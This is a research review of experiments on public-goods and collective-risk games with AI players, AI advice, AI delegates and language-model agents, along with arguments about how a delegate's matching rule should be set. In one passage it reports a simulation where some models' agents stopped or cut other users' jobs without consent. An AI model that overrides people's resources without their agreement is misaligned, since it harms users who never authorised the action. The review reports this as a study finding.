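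Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40, whatever the label or the program's rule. Groups with a player labelled AI contributed 0.4 tokens less on average (90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more). Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label is smaller than 5 tokens. Their interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because the statistical model does not account for group members reacting to one another, and the 236 participants came from only about 80 groups. Still, the experiment would have detected a large aversion to the AI player.

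The weak effect of the program's rule is more surprising. If people respond to the others' average with a slope of about 0.57, as Suri and Watts's data imply, three people grouped with a player who always contributes 100 tokens should settle about 30 tokens above three people grouped with a player who contributes nothing. In this experiment, the averages for the three rules largely overlapped, and participants contributed only 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had contributed in the previous round.

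Mutzner and colleagues suggest that seeing only totals made any single member's behaviour harder to notice. But a full contributor adds 37.5 tokens to each person's earnings in every round, which is a large amount to overlook. The low stakes may also have mattered, since a participant's whole endowment for a round was worth less than 7 pence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the label than about how people respond to an AI that reciprocates.

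In two-person games the label can matter more. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review a repeated prisoner's dilemma by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who told participants, truthfully or falsely, whether their partner was a person or a bot. The bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to return its cooperation. Mutzner and colleagues cite a finding by Makovi and colleagues that people cooperate less when they believe all their partners are machines. The label probably made no difference in the groups of four because most members were human and nobody could see who had contributed what.

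### Groups whose members may consult an AI

An AI can also affect a group without playing in it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had participants from the University of Bonn's subject pool play the standard game once, online, in April 2026. Participants in the two main conditions could not use AI. The researchers told 81 of them that nobody in their group could use it, and 80 that some of the others might be using it to decide.

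| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution (of 20 tokens) | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Contribution expected from the others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Contribution they thought others consider appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |
| Free riders | 12% | 13% |
| Slope of the conditional cooperators' tables | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The possibility that others were using AI lowered contributions by 22 per cent. Atella-Suri and Kube give 29 per cent because they express the difference as a percentage of the lower figure. The evidence is only moderately strong. If there were no effect, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 4 per cent of the time, and a difference at least this large in either direction about 8 per cent.

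The shares of conditional cooperators and free riders did not change detectably, but the conditional cooperators matched others' contributions less closely, which would make contributions settle at a considerably lower level. If the intercept in the first condition equalled that of the average Zurich table, a group of conditional cooperators would settle at about 16 tokens. In the second condition, where the intercept was 0.75 higher and the slope flatter, such a group would settle at about 8.5. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody in Bonn played more than one round.

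Participants' contributions fell by two tokens, but their expectations of others' contributions fell by only half a token, so lower expectations do not fully explain the drop. They also felt less close to group members who might be using AI, rating closeness at 5.0 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.2 in the other condition.

Atella-Suri and Kube also ran a weakest-link game, in which everybody's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody gains by free riding. They predicted that AI advice would make people more confident that everyone would choose a high effort. Instead, effort fell from 12.6 to 10.4 hours out of 20. This drop also suggests that people felt more distant from one another, although in this game they expected clearly less effort from the others too.

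Actual advice may have the opposite effect. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Jobu Babin and Chauhan in which advice from people and from generative AI both increased contributions to a public good, though human advice was more effective. However, an AI's recommendations depend heavily on the model.

### Contribution tables from language models

To find out what advice participants might receive, Atella-Suri and Kube posed as participants and gave ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast the same tasks 100 times each. For the single contribution, ChatGPT recommended contributing 0 tokens in 95 runs. Gemini recommended 0 in 43 runs and all 20 in 54.

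Atella-Suri and Kube also asked both models how to fill in the contribution table. ChatGPT recommended entering zero throughout in 86 per cent of runs. Gemini did so in 43 per cent and recommended perfect matching in 54 per cent. The paper doesn't report slopes, but Gemini's shares imply an average slope of about 0.54. ChatGPT's average was at most about 0.14, unless some of its other tables rose by more than one for one.

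Gemini's average is a little higher than the 0.425 of the average Zurich table, but Gemini almost always recommended either free riding or perfect matching, whereas most people who reciprocate fall somewhere in between. Even with hardly any imperfect matching, contributions could collapse among people who follow this advice, because the free riders would lead the matchers to contribute less. If four people each asked Gemini separately, there is only about a 10 per cent chance (0.57⁴) that none of them would receive a table of zeros.

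These answers are weak evidence of how a delegate would behave. They come from two fast, lightweight models asked in one way, and each answer was a recommendation for a single round. A model that recommends matching might not match when it plays ten rounds with partners who contribute little.

### Handing the decision over

The human evidence on delegation comes mainly from the collective-risk game, which, unlike the standard game, has a target. Six players each start with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, everybody keeps whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, everybody loses all their savings with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90 per cent, and none did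 when it was 10 per cent.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that people who delegate to artificial agents succeed more often in this game. One possible reason is that a delegate keeps to its plan after a disappointing round, when a person might give up. But a higher success rate does not by itself show that delegates contribute more than the people they play for would have, because groups can also succeed more often by spreading the same total more evenly over players and rounds. The result also may not carry over to the standard game, which has no target.

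Delegating a decision to an AI can also change how the other players behave. Atella-Suri and Kube describe an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which an AI took over one player's decision in several two-player games. The other players became less cooperative, less fair and less trusting when they knew about the AI's role, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI. In the Bonn experiment, uncertainty alone lowered contributions. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the AI might have been making decisions in Dvorak's experiment and giving advice in Bonn.

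Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated people who instruct a delegate once and then leave it to play. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each received a general instruction, such as to be "prosocial" or "self-interested", and described a strategy in words. The same model then turned the description into a program that played 20 rounds. In each round a player either contributed or kept its money, knowing only how many players had contributed in earlier rounds. A person could read the program before delegating to it, much as an experimenter reads a contribution table.

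The researchers then let simulated users copy the model and the instruction of users who had earned more. In larger groups this led to populations dominated by selfish instructions, with low earnings for everyone. In the public-goods game, though, members of larger groups also had much less incentive to contribute. The program doubled every contribution and divided it among all the members, so the marginal per capita return was 0.5 in groups of four and only 0.03 in groups of 64.

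The users in this study revised their delegates only because the simulation made them. Real users may be slower to change an instruction, or may care about things besides earning more than others. The study is a useful warning about one kind of pressure on delegates, but it provides no evidence of how strong that pressure is among people.

### Groups made up of language models

The early experiments in which models play one another already look dated. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could fine and reward one another and a group without that option. The instructions did not include a goal.

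| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less cooperative. The comparison between models supports this, but the three o3-mini rows show contributions rising with the amount of reasoning. In the human experiment on which they based their design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

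*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team as *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large increasingly kept their money as a known last round approached. Newer models have since replaced all three.

By April 2026 the gap between reasoning and other models had largely closed, at least among models told to be selfish. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including a three-player public-goods game with a return of 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) almost always refused to cooperate when they played once. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it kept its money in about 80 per cent of the public-goods games. Contributing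 nothing was the dominant strategy, so the newer models were following their instructions.

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The table shows the models' average earnings across the four games, scaled so that 0 per cent is what they would earn if nobody cooperated and 100 per cent what they would earn if everybody did.

| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
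|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation, full history | New partners each round, who also see how past partners had behaved towards others | 23% |
| Reputation, simple history | New partners each round, who see only the player's own past rounds | 32% |
| Repetition | The same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediator | Players may let a third party choose for them, following a plan announced in advance | 70% |
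| Contract | Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does | 80% |

Contracts and mediators did better than repetition, although in theory all three can support full cooperation. Under repetition, models have to recognise without any agreement that their partners will reciprocate, whereas a mediator or contract spells out what will happen. The models also had trouble with reciprocity when their partners changed. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and refused to cooperate 80 to 100 per cent of the time when the partner had refused.

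When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned most, cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to almost 100 per cent. Willis and colleagues found the opposite, but the games in Tewolde's study had only two or three players, and users could switch models but not instructions. Switching to whatever earns most can apparently raise or lower cooperation, depending on whether cooperating is profitable.

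*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) directly compares the decline in human contributions with the behaviour of eleven language models in a public-goods game. In the first round, eight of the models contributed amounts close enough to the human average to pass a test set in advance. By the last round, none did. Seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less.

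The comparison also included simple simulated players. Contributions by conditional cooperators modelled on the 2001 contribution tables fell from 48 to 7 per cent of their money, much as people's did. Contributions by a learner that becomes more likely to repeat whatever has paid well fell by only 3 percentage points. This agrees with the Zurich simulations, in which matching alone was enough to produce a realistic decline. The result is weaker evidence about learning, because this learner is only one of many possible kinds, and people in the easiest black box learned much faster than it did.

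The option to punish also had a different effect than it has among people. In four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, final contributions were lower with punishment than without it, by as much as 53 percentage points. Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human participants would therefore draw wrong conclusions about the decline in contributions and about punishment, one of the best-known ways of stopping it.

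### Whether models respond to their partners

A model that keeps contributing in a group of its own copies may be reciprocating, or it may contribute the same amount whatever the others do. To tell these apart, Huynh and colleagues (October 2026) ran collective-risk experiments in which a single model played with five scripted partners who always contributed 0, 2 or 4 units. The table compares the games with partners who contributed 0 or 4 units to games among copies of the same model.

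| Total contributed over ten rounds (of 40) | Partners always contribute 0 | Partners are copies | Partners always contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

The first three models resemble people with hump-shaped contribution tables, contributing less both when the others gave nothing and when they gave the maximum. Cutting back in the second case is sensible in this game, since five partners who contribute 4 units each reach the target in six rounds without help. The target was out of reach when the partners contributed nothing, and a player who understood this would have stopped. Qwen3-235B did the reverse of conditional cooperation and contributed the most with these partners, including about 12 units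 after its group could no longer succeed.

The risk had little effect on how much the models contributed. When missing the target had no consequences, contributing could not benefit anybody, yet four of the five models still gave between 18 and 37 units. By default, they seem to give an equal share of the target or more, whether or not the target matters. Huynh and colleagues then reworded the instructions neutrally and added that only the player's own final payment mattered. In the game without risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite now gave almost nothing and Qwen3-235B gave 4.8 units, but Grok 4.20 still gave 36.7.

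When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more on average at a given level of risk, but in the game they contributed about the same amount whichever strategy that was. A very cautious player might do the same, so the contributions in the game without risk are clearer evidence of a fixed habit. People who delegate to a model therefore can't assume it will act on the payoffs just because it can explain them.

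In some games, scripted partners also copied the group, contributing whichever of 0, 2 and 4 was nearest to the other players' average in the previous round. They began at 2 and stayed there no matter what the model did, because one player in six could not move the average enough to change the rounded number. The coarse rounding kept one low contributor from pulling the group down, but it also meant that the model lost nothing in later rounds by giving less.

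One unreliable member did more harm when the group had no margin for missing contributions. Copies of Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so their groups almost always narrowly missed the target. When one Qwen3-235B joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had never failed on their own, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. A Grok 4.20 player could bring a group of Qwen players up to the target by contributing more than its share. But most other models contributed less as the number of Grok players increased, and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units in a group with five of them.

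These results don't settle whether a steady contributor would raise contributions among models in a game without a target, as one did among people in Suri and Watts's networks. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes an experiment designed to test this. Groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 included zero, one or two steady contributors, and the return was 0.3. Each of the 36 conditions had only three sessions, so a difference between any two conditions would be detectable only if it were very large.

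A measured response may also depend on details that should not matter. In a repeated two-person game, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. They ran 10,000 pairs of agents with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20, in five languages. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models.

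When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Someone who tested a delegate with amounts in euros therefore could not be sure that it would respond the same way to amounts in cents. The models' next moves also generally depended more on their own last move than on their partner's.

### Agents that act for different people

The games described so far leave out most of a deployed delegate's work, such as finding out what the others want and carrying out the decision. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) came closer by simulating four workplaces in which every user has a separate agent. In one of them, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Each agent knows its own user's jobs and can message the other agents. Holding back a less important job is a loss to one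 user but leaves more for the rest, so the situation resembles a public-goods game. They compared these teams of agents with a single agent that coordinated for everybody.

| Share of the best possible result | One agent per user, with messages | One agent per user, no messages | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 7% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 2% | 32% |

The losses came more from nobody taking charge than from greed. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent, and that of GPT-5.6-sol agents fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The GPT agents and those running on Qwen3.8-max stopped or cut other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

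Adding an agent whose only task was to direct the others improved results at every team size. When these teams were also told to rank jobs by value, they beat the coordinator with four or eight users. Simple instructions also helped in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. Giving every agent three rules, chiefly not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator reached 84.3 per cent without those rules. An apparent failure to cooperate among delegates can therefore result from missing instructions, which a better matching rule would not supply.

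Paliskara and colleagues measured success against the simulated users' stated needs. No real user read the outcome, complained or changed the instructions, so the experiment can't show whether real users would correct a passive or overbearing delegate, or how quickly. Every game between models described here has the same limitation. It matters for the decline in contributions because people who see their delegate contribute while others hold back may well tell it to stop.

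Delegates that run on the same model can also all make the same mistake, which testing one delegate at a time can't reveal. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads after receiving a tip about which to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

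Ezaki and colleagues also mixed agents with 240 people in 24 groups. The more agents a group contained, the more uneven the traffic became, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. If each of those agents had been driving for a principal, the warning would have hurt the principals and benefited the people without a delegate.

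## Setting the matching rule of an AI delegate

A contribution table is already an instruction to a delegate. In the Zurich experiments, the experimenter carried it out, and the participant could no longer step in. An AI delegate could apply the same 21 numbers in every round.

Whoever sets up such a delegate has at least four rules to choose from. The delegate could:

1. carry out the principal's own table;
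2. match perfectly, contributing what the others contributed on average in the previous round;
3. give somewhat more than the others did;
4. give everything, whatever the others do.

### Tables that people filled in for a delegate

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, modelled their delegates' instructions on the strategy method. They recruited 460 people online for a collective-risk game in groups of four. Each person had 40 coins, and each group had to contribute 80 within ten rounds or face a 50 per cent chance of losing its savings. 284 of the participants programmed an agent to play for them. They chose its opening contribution, a short contribution table for the early game, a second table for the later game, and the level of the common account at which the agent would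 switch tables.

Only 16 of the 284 participants programmed their agent to give the same amount whatever the others did. People can evidently write conditional instructions, although a table with several rows also prompts them to, as Katuščák and Miklánek showed with random numbers.

When players could choose among five contributions per round, 91 per cent of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of the groups that delegated to agents. The delegating groups aimed at roughly the right total, but some overshot it and others fell short because nobody could adjust an agent during the game. In an unexpected second game, people in delegating groups that had failed raised their agents' contributions. Groups that had played for themselves and failed gave even less than before, though there were only seven of them. Principals can apparently correct an agent's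 table after seeing its results.

An earlier experiment gave principals fewer numbers to set. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, had 48 people choose an opening contribution, a threshold for the others' total in the previous round, and what the agent should give when that total was above, at or below the threshold. Seven of their eight groups reached the target, compared with 13 of 15 groups in which each person picked one of five ready-made agents and 8 of 12 groups that played without agents. With so few groups, the advantage of delegating could easily be chance, and it did not appear in the 2025 experiment.

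The two ready-made agents that people picked most often were one that always gave a fair share and one that gave only when the others had given little. The second is the reverse of conditional cooperation, but it makes sense in a game with a target, where filling a gap can save everybody's money. The standard game has no such loss to prevent, so a table that a principal wrote for one kind of shared cost may be quite wrong for another.

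A principal may also instruct a delegate to act differently than she would herself. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the research centre RC Trust, describes experiments in which people instructed an agent through rules, goals, training data or prompts, and reports that delegating itself appeared to shift their choices.

Instructions in words leave more to the model than a table does. When Willis and colleagues asked for strategies that were, for example, "prosocial" or "altruistic", the typical program by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini resembled a rule of contributing if at least one of the three others had just done so. The typical program by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was closer to contributing only if all three had. A principal who typed the same word would therefore get a delegate that keeps contributing alongside two free riders from one model, but one that stops if there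 is a single free rider from another. Willis and colleagues found this difference by running every program against all 5,461 sequences of contributions that its partners could produce in a short game. A designer could run the same check on a delegate before anyone uses it.

### Arguments about the four rules

The argument for having the delegate follow the principal's table is that the money is hers. If she wants to give half of what the others give, a designer who raises that to a full match without telling her is spending her money on the designer's idea of fairness.

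But the table may not express what she wants. If she has misunderstood the payoffs, as many participants do, a delegate will keep repeating her mistake, whereas she would learn from her earnings. People also tend to give more in live play than their tables specify, so the table may understate what she would give. A designer can reduce both problems by showing the principal the payoffs and a few simulated games, and then letting her fill in the table again. The delegate should follow the revised table, even if she still wants to give half.

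*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better than directly committing mistakes* offers some theoretical reassurance to principals who get their tables slightly wrong. In its evolutionary model, a somewhat flawed strategy that an agent executes perfectly does better than a good strategy whose owner makes errors from round to round. This may not apply to matching rules, though, because the modelled game has a target, and consistently matching too little is a different kind of flaw from an occasional error.

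Perfect matching needs no estimate of anyone's preferences. Its main attraction is that nobody can exploit it for long. After the opening round, each of its contributions repeats what the others gave one round earlier, so over a whole game:

total given by the delegate − total given by the average other member = opening contribution − others' average in the last round

Since everybody receives the same return from the project, the delegate's principal earns less than the average of the others by exactly this amount. If the delegate opens with 8 tokens, the principal can fall behind by at most 8 in total, even over a hundred rounds. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, prove the corresponding result for infinitely repeated games in which players either contribute or don't. Under their rule, proportional tit-for-tat,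 a player contributes with a probability of two thirds if two of her three partners contributed in the last round. The rule makes her average earnings equal those of her partners, whatever they do.

In the same theory, people who always give a fixed fraction of what the others give follow a rule between free riding and proportional tit-for-tat. Hilbe and colleagues call such rules extortionate because a player who uses one never earns less than her partners and earns more whenever anyone contributes. If everyone in a group uses such a rule, contributions end at zero, which the steady-level formula also gives for an intercept of 0 and a slope below 1. The typical human table differs from these rules only by a small positive intercept. This is the strongest reason not to make the average human table a delegate's default, but it is not a reason to overrule a principal who has knowingly chosen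 a shortfall.

A delegate that exactly matches the others' contributions never raises them, and it passes on every mistake. Giving slightly more than the others fixes both problems, at the principal's expense. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe et al., 2014), 60 people each played repeatedly against a computer program. The generous programs earned less than their human opponents, and the extortionate programs earned more than theirs. Generosity doesn't necessarily make people more cooperative either. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, experienced players cooperated about equally often with generous and extortionate programs. In long games against an opponent they knew to be a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one.

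Always giving everything is the simplest rule to explain, and the delegate's partners know what it will do next. In Suri and Watts's networks, programmed players of this kind raised other people's contributions by roughly as much as the programmed players cost. But Hilbe and colleagues point out that, in theory, unconditional givers earn exactly as much as generous reciprocators while nobody free rides, so unconditional givers can become common by chance. Free riders can then return, because few players are left who would respond to them. People may also give less when a machine is generous. In the model in *The art of compensation* (2024), adaptive players give more when the fixed agents give little and less when they give a lot. That game has a contribution target, though, which makes giving less more sensible than in the standard game.

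### One delegate among three people

The standard game gives a rough estimate of what each rule costs. Suppose that three people follow the average Zurich table, contributing 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average, and expect the others to repeat what they did in the last round. Each contributes 8 tokens in the first round. An AI delegate joins them and applies its own rule, expecting the others to average 8 in the first round. The table includes one delegate that gives more than the others by going a quarter of the way from their average to the full 20 tokens, so it gives 5 tokens if they give nothing and 12.5 if they give 10. The figures are calculated from these assumptions and don't come from a published experiment.

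| What the delegate does | Delegate settles at | Each person settles at | Principal then earns per round | Each person then earns per round | Principal's total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | 0 | 1.3 | 21.6 | 20.3 | 227 |
| Copies the average human table | 1.7 | 1.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 218 |
| Matches perfectly | 1.7 | 1.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 214 |
| Goes a quarter of the way to 20 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 19.0 | 23.4 | 195 |
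| Gives 20 | 20 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 29.1 | 148 |

One perfect matcher slows the fall in contributions but doesn't change where it ends. In round 3 the people still give 3.3 tokens, compared with 2.7 when the delegate copies the average table, but by round 10 the difference is almost gone. Because the matcher ends up giving what the people give, each person eventually has three partners who give as much as she does. Under her rule, she matches her partners only when they give 1.7 tokens, so contributions settle there. The end point is the same with two or three perfect matchers, as long as at least one member of the group follows the human table.

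Reciprocating costs the principal only 9 to 13 tokens more than free riding over ten rounds in this group, with more than half of that in the first three. Once contributions settle, it costs about 0.6 tokens per round. Generosity costs more. In the long run, each extra token that the delegate gives in every round leads each person to give 0.2 tokens more. Including the return on the token itself, the principal gets back 0.64 tokens for every token spent. She would profit from this generosity only if the people's slope were above 0.75, well above the Zurich average and above the 0.57 that Suri and Watts's results imply.

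The generous rules are much better for the group. Each extra token costs the principal 0.36 and earns the three others 1.32 between them. A principal who values a token held by the others at more than about 0.28 of her own should want the delegate to give everything. In a single round, where nobody can respond, the threshold is 0.5. The choice of rule depends on how much the principal cares about these particular people, so a designer can't settle it with data.

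This example assumes that people respond to the delegate as they would to anyone else, but real partners might respond less. Cheung's conditional cooperators reacted about twice as strongly to their less generous partner as to the more generous one, so a single generous delegate would raise their contributions by less than the average suggests. In Bonn, conditional cooperators also matched others' contributions less closely when other members might be using AI.

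People may also fail to notice how much a delegate gives. Domingos and colleagues put three people and three agents in each of 16 groups and told the people that agents were present, but not which members they were. In the groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people asked thought the humans had contributed more, though the agents had given very slightly more.

### Groups made up of delegates

If all four members use delegates, contributions depend only on the delegates' rules. Four perfect matchers keep the average contribution they start with. Each principal earns 32 tokens per round if the delegates all start by contributing 20, and 24.8 if they all start at 8.

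One free rider quickly drives down the contributions of three matching delegates. Each matcher gives two thirds of what it gave in the previous round, because one of its three partners gives nothing. If the matchers start at 20 tokens, they give 13.3, 8.9 and 5.9 in the next three rounds, and 0.5 in round ten. The decline is slower if the fourth delegate instead follows the average human contribution table. Matchers that start at 8 tokens then give 3.1 in round ten, and their contributions are still falling towards 1.7.

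Four delegates that all carry out the average human table do worse than people do. If they base each contribution on the previous round, they follow the steep decline that Fischbacher and Gächter simulated with naive beliefs, because they lack people's early generosity and lingering optimism. Over ten rounds that open at 8 tokens, each principal would earn about 17 tokens more than if nobody contributed, compared with about 29 more if contributions fell as slowly as the Zurich participants' did.

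In a group of four generous delegates that each go a quarter of the way to 20, contributions rise instead. Starting from 8 tokens, they reach 19 by round ten and approach a steady level of 5 / (1 − 0.75) = 20. The rule's slope is below 1, as in an imperfect matcher's table, but its intercept is high enough to put the steady level at the maximum.

Hilbe and colleagues show that a generous rule can deter free riding only up to a limit, beyond which free riding earns more than joining in. In the standard game, the limit is a quarter of the way from the others' average contribution to full contribution. If three delegates follow this rule and the fourth player contributes nothing, the delegates settle at 10 tokens each. The free rider then earns 32, the same as everyone earns when all four contribute everything, so a more generous rule would make free riding more profitable than cooperating.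 The three principals earn 22 each, which is more than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed but 10 less than the free rider earns.

Group size changes the limit. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, a group of eight can go only about a tenth of the way towards 20 before free riding earns more. If each token instead still pays 0.4 to every member, a larger group creates more value, and the limit rises to about a third. In Hilbe and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, where players imitate those who earn more, generous rules were the most common in groups of fewer than six, and selfish ones took over in larger groups. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* similarly concludes that a single player has less power to steer the others' earnings as the group grows.

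If all principals use delegates, they don't have to rely on matching rules. A mediator of the kind that Tewolde and colleagues tested could contribute for everybody if all four join, and otherwise leave the money of those who joined in their private accounts. This avoids the round of contributions that a delegate with a matching rule makes before it can detect a free rider.

### Opening contribution, slope and intercept

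A delegate that plays round by round needs several numbers, and human data can help set one of them, the opening contribution. People in the standard game start at about 8 to 10 tokens. How far to go beyond that depends on how much the principal is willing to risk. If a perfect matcher opens at 20 instead of 8 and the others never give anything, she takes a one-time loss of 7.2 tokens. If the others are perfect matchers who open at 8, the group's average rises to 11 for the rest of the game, and she is ahead by round four. With three people who follow the human table, the effect of a high opening fades within a few rounds, so she would probably not recover the cost.

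Human data are least suitable for setting the slope and the intercept, though they are most tempting there because the average table could supply both numbers. That table mixes deliberate shortfalls with misunderstandings and with the influence of a form that asks for 21 answers. A principal who enters 18 in the row for 20 because it seems a reasonable discount may not realise that contributions would fall towards zero if everyone applied the same discount in every row.

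It would be better to ask the person the delegate acts for directly whether it should give less than the others and, if so, to show her what a group of such delegates ends up contributing. The question should also offer a fixed contribution, since 19 per cent of Katuščák and Miklánek's participants chose one when they could.

The intercept is the amount a delegate gives when nobody else gives anything, and it affects whether a group can recover after contributions collapse. Four delegates that exactly match the others' average contribution will stay at zero once they all reach it. A delegate with an intercept of 5 tokens can restart contributions in a group of similar delegates, but its principal loses 3 tokens in every round in which the others still give nothing. She might reasonably accept this loss for a few rounds but not indefinitely. A time limit is easy to write into a delegate's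 rule but hard to enter in a contribution table.

### Speed, individuals and mistakes

A delegate could revise its expectations as slowly as people do, moving about two fifths of the way towards what it saw in the last round, or it could follow that round exactly, as the perfect matchers above do.

Slower updating protects a group against a single free rider. If three matchers move only 41.5 per cent of the way toward the others' last average contribution, as the Zurich participants did on average, their contributions fall by about 14 per cent per round instead of a third. After opening at 20, they still give 5.2 tokens in round ten instead of 0.5. But slower updating also increases the amount that the principal can lose. The most that she can fall behind the others is her opening contribution divided by the updating weight, so an opening of 8 puts about 19 tokens at risk at this weight.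 The speed doesn't affect where imperfect matchers settle, only how long they take. The Zurich average describes how people behave and isn't evidence that this speed is a good one, so the designer may as well choose the weight based on how much the principal is prepared to lose.

The delegate can also respond to the others' average or to each member separately. Matching the lowest contributor is risky because if one of four such delegates gives nothing by mistake in a single round, all four give nothing two rounds later. Matching the middle contribution of the three others ignores a single mistake, but it also ignores a permanent free rider, who would earn 44 tokens per round while the other three earn 24. People in experiments lean towards matching the lowest contributor, which helps to predict how they will react to a delegate but doesn't show which response a principal would want.

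A delegate that can see individual records can also respond to each member individually when a shared cost consists of separate payments between members. The Bayesian Reciprocator, the artificial player in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, keeps a separate estimate of each partner's motives. It often recognises a selfish partner after just a few interactions, but takes longer to tell an altruist from another reciprocator because both cooperate at first. These estimates are of limited use in the standard game, where every token benefits all members equally and the delegate can't give to one of them alone. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, describe the same limit in experiments on networks, where participants must choose one action for all their neighbours. They think the results could be very different if people could respond to each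 neighbour individually.

Repeated-game theory is most useful for deciding how a delegate should handle noise, such as failed payments, late messages and misread numbers. In the two-person prisoner's dilemma, the counterpart of perfect matching is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. If both players use it, one mistaken refusal to cooperate is enough to end mutual cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat restores cooperation by sometimes cooperating after a refusal.

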